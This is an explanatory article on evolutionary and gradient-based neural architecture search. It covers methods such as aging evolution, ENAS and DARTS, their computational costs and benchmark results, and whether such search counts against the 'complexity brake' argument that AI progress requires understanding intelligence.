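# Evolutionary search for neural architectures and learning algorithms: how it works, what it costs and what it shows about improving AI without understanding

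## Neural networks, automated design and the complexity argument

Neural architecture search is the automated design of neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. A search program proposes a network design, tests it on a task, and uses the score to choose what to try next. In the evolutionary version, the program keeps a collection of designs, makes randomly altered copies of the better ones, tests the copies and discards some designs. Researchers have applied the same method to the procedures networks use to learn, and some now use a language model to propose the alterations. The work has practical value because good designs are hard to find by hand. It is also relevant to an older dispute about whether people must understand intelligence before they can build more of it.

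### Weights and architecture

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is also numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A typical layer multiplies these by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns every negative value into zero. The next layer does the same with the results, and the last layer's output is the prediction.

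A network's architecture is the set of operations it applies and the way they connect. Networks for images rely heavily on convolution, which slides one small grid of weights across the picture, and on pooling, which shrinks the picture by, for example, keeping only the largest value in each patch. *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019), describes networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow. Of two well-known human designs that use them, ResNet adds the carried output to the later output, while DenseNet sets the two side by side.

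Two networks can have the same architecture but quite different weights, and a good network needs both to be right. People have for decades had a reliable method for finding the weights.

### One step of gradient descent

The smallest possible network has one weight *w* and one input *x*, and its prediction is *w* times *x*. In this example, the weight starts at 0.5, the input is 2 and the target, or correct answer, is 3. The prediction is therefore 1 and the error is 2.

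Training needs a single number for how bad a prediction is, the loss. A common choice is half the square of the error, which here comes to 2. The slope of this loss with respect to the weight is minus the error times the input, or −4: a tiny increase in the weight lowers the loss by about four times that increase. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope, by a fraction known as the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1,

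$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.5 - 0.1 \times (-4) = 0.9$$

and the new prediction is 1.8. A second step brings the weight to 1.14 and the prediction to 2.28. Each step removes 40% of the remaining error, so the weight closes in on 1.5, where the prediction is exactly 3.

With a learning rate of 0.6, the same first step would move the weight to 2.9 and the prediction to 5.8, further from the target than where it started, and every later step would increase the error. Someone has to choose the learning rate before gradient descent can run, and settings of this kind are called hyperparameters.

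In a network with several layers, a weight in an early layer affects the prediction only through the layers after it. Backpropagation accounts for this by starting from the error at the output and working backwards one layer at a time, multiplying at each layer by how strongly that layer's output depends on its input. One backward pass gives the slope for every weight in the network, and gradient descent then adjusts all the weights together.

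A learning algorithm is the complete procedure for setting up a model, making predictions and adjusting the model from examples. In the toy case, the procedure is to start at 0.5, multiply, then correct by the learning rate times the error times the input. Architecture search usually changes the layout and keeps the correction rule fixed. A few projects have searched for the whole procedure, including AutoML-Zero, which Google researchers published in 2020.

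### Handing the layout to a search

Gradient descent works because a small change in a weight produces a small change in the loss. A network's architecture can't always change by small amounts. It can't go from 12 layers to 12.01, for example. In *A Survey on Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020) treat this as the basic difference between training weights and designing architectures, since only weights have a continuous loss function to follow. For a long time, experts designed architectures by trial and error, which produced both ResNet and DenseNet. Some later methods partly avoid the problem by blending the candidate operations, which creates a gradient to follow.

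Automated machine learning, or AutoML, replaces some of that labour with computation. *Neural Architecture Search*, a later survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2023), defines it as automating every step of the machine learning pipeline, from cleaning the data to choosing the architecture. *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (2026) gives a narrower definition that is closer to practice, in which AutoML automates the choice of the pipeline's elements through some form of search. Those elements can include the learning rate, or even the random seed that sets the starting weights. Neural architecture search is the part of AutoML that searches for the network's layout.

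Elsken and colleagues trace neural architecture search to a 1989 paper by Miller and others, in which a genetic algorithm proposed architectures and backpropagation trained their weights. Some later researchers evolved the weights too, but gradient descent works better for networks with millions of weights that learn from labelled examples, and researchers using evolution now usually evolve only the architecture again. The field attracted wide attention only after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google released a paper on it in 2016.

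White and colleagues write the problem as one minimisation inside another:

$$\min_{a \in A} \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here *a* is an architecture and *A* is the set of architectures that can be searched. The right-hand part is ordinary training, which looks for the weights *w*\* that give a particular architecture the lowest loss on the training examples. The left-hand part is the search, which looks for the architecture that, once trained, has the lowest loss on a separate validation set.

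A large network can memorise its training examples, so researchers hold back some data, called validation data. Accuracy on this data is a better guide than training accuracy to how the network will do on new cases. Careful experimenters also keep a separate test set that the search never uses, because the best of a thousand candidates will have scored well on the validation data partly by luck. Many papers use CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

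### The space, the proposals and the scores

Elsken and colleagues divide any such search into a search space (what the program may propose), a search strategy (how it picks the next proposal) and a way of estimating performance (how it scores each one). Some fast methods combine proposing and scoring, but the division still helps in understanding most of the field.

The search space is the set of all designs the program can propose. People set its boundaries, usually around what already works. NAS-Bench-101, a popular space for image classifiers inspired by the hand-made designs ResNet and Inception, contains 423,624 architectures. Another popular space, DARTS, contains about 10<sup>18</sup>, so a search that scores a thousand of its designs samples about one in every thousand trillion. According to White and colleagues, a small space full of hand-picked decisions makes good designs easy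 to find, while a large space of more primitive parts takes longer to search but leaves room for a design that no one had thought of.

The simplest way to propose designs is to draw them at random. Evolutionary search starts with a population of designs, often random, and scores each one's fitness, usually its accuracy on held-out data. The program then picks parents from among the fitter designs, a step called selection, and makes a mutated copy of each. A mutation might add or remove a layer, insert a skip connection or change the size of a convolution. The program trains and scores the copies, adds them to the population and discards other designs to make room. After many rounds, it returns the best design it has found.

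The program keeps a mutation if it raises the score, so nobody needs to know why it helped. Elsken and colleagues note, as one of the field's shortcomings, that architecture search had so far given little insight into why particular architectures work well.

Most of the money spent on a search goes to scoring the candidates. *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) works through a typical case on CIFAR-10. Training uses the 50,000 pictures in batches of 128, so one pass through the data takes 391 steps of gradient descent. Five hundred passes take roughly 200,000 steps, or about 17 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). A search that trains 1,000 candidates this way needs about 700 GPU-days (days of work by one GPU), which is still 35 days with 20 GPUs running in parallel.

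Choosing the candidates takes very little time compared with evaluating them. In *A Hardware-Aware Framework for Accelerating Neural Architecture Search Across Modalities* (2022), a search with 2,000 evaluations takes about 9.5 GPU-hours, or about 17 seconds per candidate, because the candidates are parts of one larger network that is already trained. Even then, evaluation takes nearly all the time, and the evolutionary algorithm takes only minutes. The researchers prefer to count evaluations instead of hours because hours depend on the machine.

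GPU-days have the same weakness. *NSGA-Net* (2018) lists one search that ran on 450 Nvidia K40 processors for about seven days and another that ran on 200 V100 processors for one day. That is roughly 3,150 GPU-days against 200, but the V100 is much newer and faster, so the difference in computation was well under sixteenfold.

A unit that does not depend on the chip is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers with decimals. The first step of gradient descent above takes five: one multiplication for the prediction, a subtraction for the error, two multiplications for the size of the correction and an addition to apply it. Modern networks need so many that researchers write the totals as powers of ten. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed, and the two are easy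 to confuse.)

A search can save computation by scoring candidates on a less demanding proxy task, which might use fewer passes through the data, a fraction of the examples, lower-resolution images or a smaller version of the network. The scores will typically be too low, but that does no harm as long as better designs still score higher than worse ones. However, Elsken and colleagues cite evidence that the ranking can change dramatically when the proxy is too different from the full task, in which case the search would favor designs that suit the proxy rather than the full task.

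### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*, a response to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake human intelligence by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that faster hardware will not be enough, because human-level AI also needs the right software. That software could come from a detailed science of the brain, from copying brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. In their view, the science is moving too slowly, copying depends on the same science because a scan does not reveal how the parts behave, and research on building intelligence from scratch faces the same obstacle.

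Allen and Greaves called that obstacle the complexity brake. They argued that as people study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and their theories become more complicated, so each further step in understanding is harder than the last. The link to AI is a separate claim, quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, an online page of excerpts and argument maps: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can’t create the software" that would set off the singularity.

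The complexity brake, if it exists, slows understanding, so it slows AI only to the extent that progress in AI depends on understanding. Critics immediately disputed that dependence. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that understanding is unnecessary because scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Another reply is that selection can improve a system that nobody understands. Allen and Greaves themselves give the best-known example in a passage reprinted in *The Complexity Brake* on Arnold Kling's blog, where they credit millions of years of evolution with shaping every structure in the brain.

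Architecture search applies selection to AI itself, on a scale small enough to measure. But people defined the search space, chose how to score candidates and invented the gradient descent that trains them, and they understood a good deal when they did. How much the results count against Allen and Greaves depends on how much of the improvement came from selection and how much came from what those people had already contributed.

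## Evolving network architectures: the procedure and its early cost

### NEAT and the 2016 controller

Researchers were evolving neural networks long before they had the computers to evolve large ones. In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT, a method that evolves a network's weights and architecture together. *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) describes its three mutations: change a weight, add a connection between two existing nodes (units that add up their weighted inputs), or split a connection by inserting a new node. NEAT can also combine two networks into one, and it has a rule for keeping the population diverse. Some later evolutionary methods could classify handwritten digits, but the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 need much larger networks than these methods had produced.

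*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) made architecture search famous, using reinforcement learning rather than evolution. It trained one neural network, the controller, to write out architectures for other networks as lists of choices. For each convolutional layer, the controller picks a filter height and width, each 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, and one of four values for the number of filters. It also picks which earlier layers to link in by skip connections. The resulting network trains for 50 passes through the data, and the controller's reward is the cube of that network's validation accuracy.

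Reinforcement learning makes choices that led to high reward more likely. Zoph and Le move the controller's weights θ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_{(t-1):1};\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

where *m* is the number of architectures in a batch, *a<sub>t</sub>* is one of the *T* choices that define an architecture, *R<sub>k</sub>* is the reward for architecture *k*, and *b* is a running average of earlier rewards. If an architecture beats the average, the last bracket is positive and every choice in it becomes more probable. If it falls short, they all become less probable. As with evolution, only the score matters.

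The controller tried 12,800 architectures, training 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs. Its best design had an error rate of 4.47% on the CIFAR-10 test pictures. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which cut the error to 3.65%. This was slightly better than one version of the hand-designed DenseNet (3.74%) but worse than another (3.46%). They had also chosen the positions of the pooling layers themselves, and they tuned the training settings after the search.

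The usual estimate for this search is 22,400 GPU-days. Zoph and Le do not report how long it took. The figure comes from *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, a 2017 follow-up by Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues at Google. It reports that the search ran for 28 days on 800 GPUs, but misprints the product as "22,400 GPU-hours". The survey by White and colleagues reports only two weeks on 800 GPUs, which would halve the total. On the higher figure, each network took about 42 GPU-hours.

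### Evolution from single-layer networks

In 2017 the common view was that evolution could not match hand-designed image classifiers. Real and colleagues tested whether evolution had only lacked computation. They started with 1,000 single-layer networks that had no convolutions and classified images very badly. They chose this poor start to avoid suspicion of "rigging" the experiment with designs they already knew to be good.

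The search ran on 250 computers in parallel. Each computer repeatedly drew two networks from the population at random, deleted the less accurate one, copied the other, applied one random mutation to the copy, trained it and added it to the population. This is a form of tournament selection, in which networks compete only within a small random sample. Unlike scoring a whole generation at once, it lets a computer that finishes early start its next network without waiting for the rest.

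There were eleven mutations:

- insert a convolution at a random place, or remove one;
- insert a connection that passes its input on unchanged;
- add a skip connection between random layers, or remove one;
- change a convolution's filter size, its number of output channels, or its stride (how many pixels the filter moves at a time);
- change the learning rate;
- reset the weights;
- change nothing, which simply gives the network more training.

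A mutation to a number usually replaced it with a value between half and twice the original, so a convolution with 10 channels could end up with 5 to 20. Hardware capacity was the only upper limit on a network's depth and size.

Real and colleagues write that they chose these mutations for their similarity to what a human designer might do to improve an architecture. This affects how much credit the search deserves. The population began without convolutions, but the mutations could insert convolutions and skip connections as finished parts, so the search had to find where to put them but did not have to invent them.

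Each copy trained for 25,600 steps, too few to train a large network fully. To make up for this, a child kept its parent's weights in every layer whose shape had not changed, so training accumulated down the generations. But this meant a mediocre architecture could win because its ancestors had happened to get more training. In a set of smaller experiments, the researchers reset all the weights in populations that had stopped improving. Accuracy dropped at first, but after three resets it tended to end up higher than before.

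Five full runs reached an average test accuracy of 94.1% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and each run took about 9×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The best network reached 94.6%. The 4×10<sup>20</sup> FLOP reported with that result is the total for all five runs, which is the right figure because selecting the best network required all five. Real and colleagues do not convert their FLOP figures to GPU-days. *Searching Toward Pareto-Optimal Device-Aware Neural Architectures* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2018) lists the search at 2,500 GPU-days, and *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (Wistuba, Rawat and Pedapati, 2019) lists it at 2,600.

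The evolved network was more accurate than the original ResNet (93.4%) but less accurate than two newer hand-designed networks, Wide ResNet (96.0%) and DenseNet (96.7%). (Zoph and Le report 96.5% for a DenseNet of the same size.) That version of Wide ResNet was inside the search space, so evolution could have found it but didn't. Wide ResNet also has nearly seven times as many weights as the best evolved network.

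To see what selection contributed, Real and colleagues ran a control in which networks reproduced and died at random. It reached only 87.3% accuracy in the same time on the same hardware. This comparison overstates the benefit of selection, because the control used only 2×10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, about 450 times less than a normal run. Random changes produced mostly small networks that trained quickly, so most of the time went on setting them up. A second control kept selection but started children from fresh weights. It reached 92.2% with as much computation as a normal run, so inheriting weights added about two percentage points.

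Some evolved designs stack convolutions with no non-linear function between them, which is mathematically the same as a single linear operation. An engineer who knew this would merge them, but the fitness score measured only accuracy, so the redundancy could stay.

### The NASNet cell

Later searches gave up most of this freedom. Zoph and colleagues noticed that successful hand-made networks such as ResNet and Inception repeat the same small pattern many times, so they fixed the overall layout by hand and searched only for the pattern, which they called a cell. The resulting network, NASNet, is a stack of two kinds of cell. Normal cells keep the picture at the same size, and reduction cells halve its height and width. Cells of the same kind share a structure, but each has its own weights.

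With this arrangement, researchers can search on small pictures and use the result on large ones. After finding a good cell on CIFAR-10, they stack more copies of it, add filters and train the bigger network on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Zoph and colleagues chose operations for the cell that appeared often in the literature on image networks. Their search, which again used a reinforcement-learning controller, took four days on 500 GPUs, or 2,000 GPU-days.

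Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, ran evolution in the same space. In their version, a cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it and builds on them in five steps, called pairwise combinations. Each combination takes two available results, which may be the same one, applies an operation to each, and adds them. Later combinations can use the sum. Any results still unused after the fifth combination become the cell's output. The eight possible operations are five kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling, and leaving the input unchanged.

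The number of possible cells follows from this. The first combination has two results to choose from, the second has three, and so on up to six for the fifth. Every combination makes two such choices, and also picks two operations out of eight. A cell therefore has

$$8^{10} \times (2 \times 3 \times 4 \times 5 \times 6)^2 \approx 5.6 \times 10^{14}$$

possible encodings. The normal and reduction cells are independent, so the total for a network is the square of this, about 3×10<sup>29</sup>. Many encodings describe the same network, since swapping the two halves of a sum changes nothing. Removing those duplicates alone shrinks the total by a factor of about a thousand. A full run tested 20,000 networks, so it saw almost none of the space. That can only work if good designs are common or tend to lie close to each other.

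### Aging evolution

The evolutionary procedure itself is short:

1. Create 100 random architectures, train each one for 25 passes through the data and record its validation accuracy.
2. Draw 25 networks from the population at random. The same one can come up more than once.
3. Copy the architecture of the most accurate of the 25 and mutate the copy.
4. Train the new network, record its accuracy and add it to the population.
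5. Remove the oldest network, however accurate it is.
6. Go back to step 2 until the run has trained 20,000 networks, then return the most accurate one of the whole run.

In 95% of cycles, the program applies one of two mutations to a copy of the parent, and in the other 5% it leaves the copy unchanged. An operation mutation randomly picks one of the two cells, one of its five combinations and one half of that combination, then replaces the operation there with a random one from the list. There are 20 such places with seven alternatives at each, so one operation mutation can turn an architecture into any of 140 others. A hidden-state mutation picks a place in the same way but changes which earlier result feeds into it, as long as this creates no loop.

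Suppose a population has five networks, A, B, C, D and E, from oldest to youngest, with accuracies of 91%, 86%, 89%, 87% and 88%. In one cycle, the program samples three of them, B, C and E. C is the most accurate of the three, so it becomes the parent, even though A, which wasn't sampled, is more accurate. The program replaces one of C's pooling operations with a convolution to make a new network, F, then trains F, which reaches 90%. It adds F to the population and removes A because A is the oldest. The program keeps A's score on record and will return A at the end if no network beats 91%.

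The usual rule would have removed B, the worst of the sample. A would have stayed in the population, possibly for the rest of the run, with many more chances to become a parent. This is a problem if A scored well by luck. Training is partly random, so the same architecture can score 91% once and 88% the next time. Real and colleagues suspect that under the usual rule a lucky network can fill the population with its descendants. Aging removes every network after 100 cycles in the actual search, so a design can last only if its copies and near-copies also score well when they are trained.

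The sample size controls how strongly the search favours the most accurate network in the population. With samples of 25 from a population of 100, that network becomes the parent in about 22% of cycles. With a sample of one, accuracy would not affect the choice of parent.

In small experiments across five combinations of dataset and search space, aging gave significantly higher accuracy in four. The exception was a black-and-white version of ImageNet, where the runs were extremely short. There is less evidence for the explanation. To test it, the researchers built a toy problem with no neural networks, in which the program evolves strings of zeros and ones and the score is the share of zeros plus random noise. Aging did as well as the usual rule on short strings and better on long ones. They call this circumstantial evidence, so to some extent they adopted aging because it scored better,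 with only a guess as to why.

### Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search

Search methods are hard to compare across papers because each paper tends to use its own search space and training method. Real and colleagues removed most of these differences by running evolution, reinforcement learning and random search in the same space, with the same code for building and training networks. They first tuned evolution and reinforcement learning separately, then ran each of the three methods five times, with up to 20,000 networks per run.

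Evolution improved faster than reinforcement learning at the start, reaching half of the maximum accuracy in roughly half the time. By the end, the two were about equally accurate, and both did better than random search. The researchers then enlarged the best designs and trained them fully. The evolved networks were about as accurate as those from reinforcement learning but needed less computation per picture. Compared with the networks from random search, they needed about the same computation and were more accurate.

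Evolution's advantages were early speed and simplicity, since it has no controller to train, rather than better final networks. Real and colleagues warn that their findings may hold only for the spaces and datasets they used, although evolution also did at least as well as reinforcement learning in five smaller comparisons. Random search was a stronger rival in later work. Wistuba and colleagues report that Li and Talwalkar (2019) used it to find image networks at least as good as those from established search methods.

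Each run took 3,150 GPU-days (450 Nvidia K40 processors for about a week), or about 3.8 GPU-hours per candidate. Wistuba and colleagues write "3,150 GPU hours" in their text, but this is a misprint. Their tables give the figure in GPU-days, and 3,150 hours would have allowed less than ten minutes of GPU time per network.

The correct figure covers only one run. The comparison took fifteen runs, or about 47,000 GPU-days, which would be about 130 years on a single GPU. The best-known network it produced, AmoebaNet-A, was the most accurate design from all five evolution runs, so the search behind it took nearly 16,000 GPU-days, not counting the tuning.

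Wistuba and colleagues' tables allow a rough comparison of the early searches on CIFAR-10. The last two rows show two sizes of Shake-Shake, a hand-designed network.

| Network | Method | GPU-days of search | Weights (millions) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 controller design | Reinforcement learning | 22,400 | 37.4 | 3.65% |
| 2017 evolved network | Evolution | 2,600 | 5.4 | 5.40% |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 3.3 | 3.41% |
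| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution | 3,150 | 3.2 | 3.34% |
| Shake-Shake, small | People | – | 2.9 | 3.55% |
| Shake-Shake, large | People | – | 26.2 | 2.86% |

The NASNet search ran on P100 processors, which can be twice as fast as the K40s used in the AmoebaNet-A search, so it may well have used more computation despite the lower number. Among the small networks, AmoebaNet-A classified seven more pictures out of 10,000 correctly than NASNet-A, a difference of 0.07 percentage points, and 21 more than the hand-designed Shake-Shake.

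### The AmoebaNet records

AmoebaNet-A became famous for its results on ImageNet. With 87 million weights, it ranked the correct label first for 82.8% of the pictures, compared with 82.7% for NASNet-A and 82.9% for PNASNet-5, another product of automated search. Real and colleagues then enlarged it until they ran out of memory. At 469 million weights it reached 83.9%, a record at the time. This last gain came from people enlarging the design, not from the search.

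The paper presents AmoebaNet-A as the first evolved image classifier to surpass hand-designed ones. The best hand-designed network in its comparison reached 81.5% accuracy. The comparison omits the hand-designed SENet because its published result was for a different version of ImageNet. Zoph and colleagues list SENet at 82.7%. If that figure is comparable, AmoebaNet-A led by 0.1 percentage points before its final enlargement, though with far fewer weights (87 million against SENet's 146 million).

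People also learned from the evolved designs by finding patterns in them, then testing or extending those patterns by hand. The final populations had far more connections running into the output of each cell than random designs do. Real and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of these connections and confirmed that accuracy rises with the number, as the designers of an earlier network called ResNeXt had already found. In another case, they looked at which mutations were still raising scores late in a run and made more changes of the same kind themselves. The resulting network, AmoebaNet-D, won a Stanford competition for the cheapest training on ImageNet, at $49.30.

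None of the accuracy records lasted long. Before the end of 2018, another team had enlarged AmoebaNet-A again and reached 84.3% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a related network, AmoebaNet-B, had set a record low error of 2.13%. In 2019, Wistuba and colleagues listed a search by Cai and others that had reached an error of 2.08% in 8.33 GPU-days. A single run of aging evolution had used hundreds of times as many.

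## How the cost fell from thousands of GPU-days to GPU-hours

The cost of an architecture search equals the number of candidates it scores, *N*, multiplied by the average cost of scoring one, *c*:

$$\text{search cost} = N \times c$$

The AmoebaNet-A search scored 20,000 networks at about 3.8 GPU-hours each, or about 3,150 GPU-days in total. Cutting that to one GPU-day would mean scoring six networks instead of 20,000, or spending about four seconds on each network instead of nearly four hours. In Elsken and colleagues' terms, the number of networks depends mostly on the search strategy, and the time spent on each depends mostly on how performance is estimated.

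Some researchers tried to reduce *N* by choosing candidates more carefully. Progressive NAS, from 2017, starts with simple cells and works up to more complex ones. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) list Progressive NAS as using 100 GPUs for a day and a half, or 150 GPU-days, about one-thirteenth of the GPU time of the NASNet search. The larger savings came from reducing *c*.

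### ENAS: one set of weights for every candidate

Pham and colleagues noticed that earlier searches wasted computation by training each candidate fully just to measure its accuracy, then discarding the trained weights. Their method, ENAS, keeps the weights and shares them among all candidates.

Suppose a network has three layers, and each layer can use any one of four operations. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible architectures, and a conventional search might have to train all of them. With weight sharing, researchers build one large network that contains all four operations at every layer, 12 in total. Each candidate is a path through this network that uses one operation per layer. Two candidates with the same operation in the second layer share its weights, so training one candidate partly trains the other.

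The saving grows quickly with the size of the space. In one ENAS experiment, each candidate network has 12 layers with a choice of six operations at each, and any layer can also receive skip connections from earlier ones. This allows 1.6×10<sup>29</sup> architectures, but the large network contains only 72 operations, plus the parts that join the skip connections.

ENAS uses a controller trained by reinforcement learning, as Zoph and Le did, and alternates between two phases:

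1. The program holds the controller fixed and goes once through 45,000 training pictures in batches of 128. For each batch, the controller draws one architecture, and gradient descent adjusts the shared weights that this architecture uses.
2. The program holds the shared weights fixed and trains the controller, typically for 2,000 steps. The controller draws an architecture, and its reward is that architecture's accuracy on a batch of validation pictures, using the shared weights as they are.

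The CIFAR-10 search repeats this 310 times. The controller then draws several architectures, and the program scores each on a single batch and retrains the best one from scratch.

If every round had the typical 2,000 controller steps, the search scored at least 620,000 architectures, about 30 times as many as the AmoebaNet-A search. So ENAS saved compute without reducing *N*. It trained the shared network once, after which each score took only a fraction of a second. The drawback is that the shared weights are a compromise between many architectures, so a candidate's score may be a poor guide to how well it would do with its own weights.

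The ENAS search for a cell took 11.5 hours on one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti. Pham and colleagues claim that ENAS uses more than a thousand times fewer GPU-hours than NASNet, which they say took 32,400 to 43,200. Those figures give a ratio of roughly 3,000, although the two searches used different processors. The ENAS network had an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, against 2.65% for NASNet-A, or 24 more mistakes in 10,000 pictures. Both networks were trained with CutOut, which blanks out part of each training picture.

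### DARTS: architecture as a set of proportions

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, got rid of the controller too. A network can't have half a layer, but it can run several operations side by side and add up their outputs in adjustable proportions. DARTS does this at every connection in the cell. For the connection from point *i* to point *j*, the output is

$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o \in O} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o^{(i,j)})}{\sum_{o' \in O} \exp(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)})} \, o(x)$$

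where *x* is the input, *O* is the set of candidate operations, and each operation *o* has its own adjustable number α. The fraction, known as a softmax, turns these numbers into positive proportions that add up to one. With three operations and α values of 1, 0 and −1, the proportions are 67%, 24% and 9%. All the α values start at zero, so every operation begins with an equal share.

A small change in α now produces a small change in the loss, so gradient descent can adjust the architecture as well as the weights. The problem is the same minimisation inside a minimisation as before, but with continuous numbers in place of a list of architectures:

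$$\min_{\alpha} \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$$

The weights *w* minimise the loss on one half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, and the α values minimise the loss on the other half. When Liu and colleagues instead fitted both to all the pictures at once, the error of the final network rose from 2.76% to 3.56%, probably because the architecture was overfitting.

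Solving this exactly would mean training the weights to completion after every small change in α. DARTS takes a single training step instead and follows the slope

$$\nabla_{\alpha} L_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha),\, \alpha\big)$$

where ξ is the size of that step. The program then updates the weights and repeats. A cheaper version, called first-order, sets ξ to zero, which ignores the effect of the architecture on the weights.

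Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with one weight, *w*, and one architecture parameter, α. The training loss is (*w* − α)² and the validation loss is α*w* − 2α + 1. Training would make *w* equal to α, which would make the validation loss (α − 1)², so the best answer is α = 1, with a loss of zero. The first-order version treats *w* as a constant, so it calculates the slope of the validation loss with respect to α as *w* − 2. α therefore stops changing only when *w* is 2, and since training moves *w* towards α, both end up at 2, where the validation loss is 1. If ξ is 0.5, the single step makes *w* exactly equal to α, and the search reaches α = 1.

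When the search ends, the program keeps only the two strongest incoming connections at each point in the cell, with the strongest operation on each. It then builds a larger network from the cell and trains it from scratch. One search takes a day on a GTX 1080 Ti. Liu and colleagues ran four searches, which took 4 GPU-days in total, and kept the best cell. The network built from that cell had an error of 2.76%. Four runs of the first-order version took 1.5 GPU-days and led to an error of 3.00%.

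### Why DARTS can collapse to skip connections

DARTS sometimes produces very bad networks. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) tested it on simplified versions of its search space. In one version, each connection could be a convolution or a skip connection, and DARTS chose skip connections almost everywhere. A cell like that has few weights and can't learn much. In another version, the alternative to convolution was an operation that replaced its input with random noise. DARTS selected the noise for five of the eight operations in a cell.

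The validation loss kept falling while the networks that DARTS would have selected got worse, because the loss measured the whole mixture and the final network contains only a small part of it.

There are several explanations for the collapse, and they may all be partly right. *DARTS-* (2020) argues that skip connections are not only candidates for the final network but also make the large mixed network easier to train, since they help the error signal reach the early layers. Gradient descent therefore raises their share even where a convolution would be better in the final network. *Fair DARTS* (2019) attributes the collapse to the softmax, which makes operations compete for a fixed total, so any gain for skip connections is a loss for the rest. In its test, skip connections ended up with the largest share in 11 of 19 layers. *DARTS+* (2019) reports that the collapse occurs when the search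 runs for many passes through the data, so more computation can make the result worse.

Zela and colleagues attribute the failure to the final step, which replaces a mixture with single operations. If the search has ended in a narrow valley of the loss, even a small move away from it raises the loss sharply, and this is a large move. They measured how sharply the validation loss curves around the chosen α values, and across 24 architectures from one search space this curvature had a 0.87 correlation with test error. They then stopped the search when the curvature rose quickly, which reduced the average error in the noise experiment from 6.95% to 4.17%. To find this remedy, they had to analyze why the search failed, because its own score was still improving.

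ENAS and DARTS can do much worse than choosing an architecture at random. *Neural Architecture Search without Training* (Mellor, Turner and colleagues, 2020) reproduces results from NAS-Bench-201, a set of 15,625 small architectures that other researchers had already trained. ENAS and both versions of DARTS ended with a test accuracy of exactly 54.30%, so they probably chose the same network. Architectures drawn at random average 86.61%. Mellor and colleagues caution that the benchmark fixes the training settings, which may have put DARTS at a disadvantage.

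### GDAS: one operation at a time

DARTS runs every candidate operation at every training step. Dong and Yang (2019) avoid this in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* with GDAS, a method that samples one operation per connection at each step and runs only that one.

A random draw normally has no slope for gradient descent to follow. GDAS gets around this by adding random noise to the logarithm of each operation's probability and picking the largest total, which is equivalent to drawing from those probabilities. The network runs only the chosen operation on the forward pass, but the program calculates the slope on the backward pass as if the choice had been a softmax mixture. Running one of eight candidate operations instead of all of them cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of about eight, although the search needs more steps.

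One GDAS search for only the normal cell takes just under four hours on an Nvidia V100, and the resulting network has an error of 2.82% with 2.5 million weights. Dong and Yang designed the reduction cell by hand, after noticing that the ones other searches found were usually simple. Searching for both cells takes about five hours and gives an error of 2.93%. They ran each search four times and kept the best cell, so the 2.82% network took about 16 hours of searching in total.

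### Scoring networks without training them

Mellor and colleagues removed training from the search. They score an untrained network, with random weights, by how differently it responds to different pictures. The score relies on units that turn negative values into zero. For any picture, each unit is either on (it passes its value along) or off (it outputs zero), so the network's response can be written as a string of ones and zeros. If two pictures produce the same string, it will be hard to train the network to tell them apart.

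For every pair of pictures in a batch, the program counts the units that are in the same state for both. It puts the counts in a table, the matrix *K*, and the score is

$$s = \log |K|$$

where |*K*| is the determinant, which is large when the strings differ. With four units and two pictures, strings that differ in one place give a table with 4, 3 in the first row and 3, 4 in the second. The determinant is 4 × 4 − 3 × 3 = 7, and its natural logarithm is 1.95. If the strings differ in all four places, the determinant is 16 and the score rises to 2.77. If they are identical, the determinant is zero and the score is minus infinity.

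The search draws 100 architectures at random, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. On NAS-Bench-201 this took 30 seconds on one GPU and found networks with an average test accuracy of 92.81%. Aging evolution reached 93.92%, but used 12,000 seconds (over three hours) of training time. The most accurate network in each sample of 100 averaged 93.84%, so the highest-scoring network was often not the most accurate.

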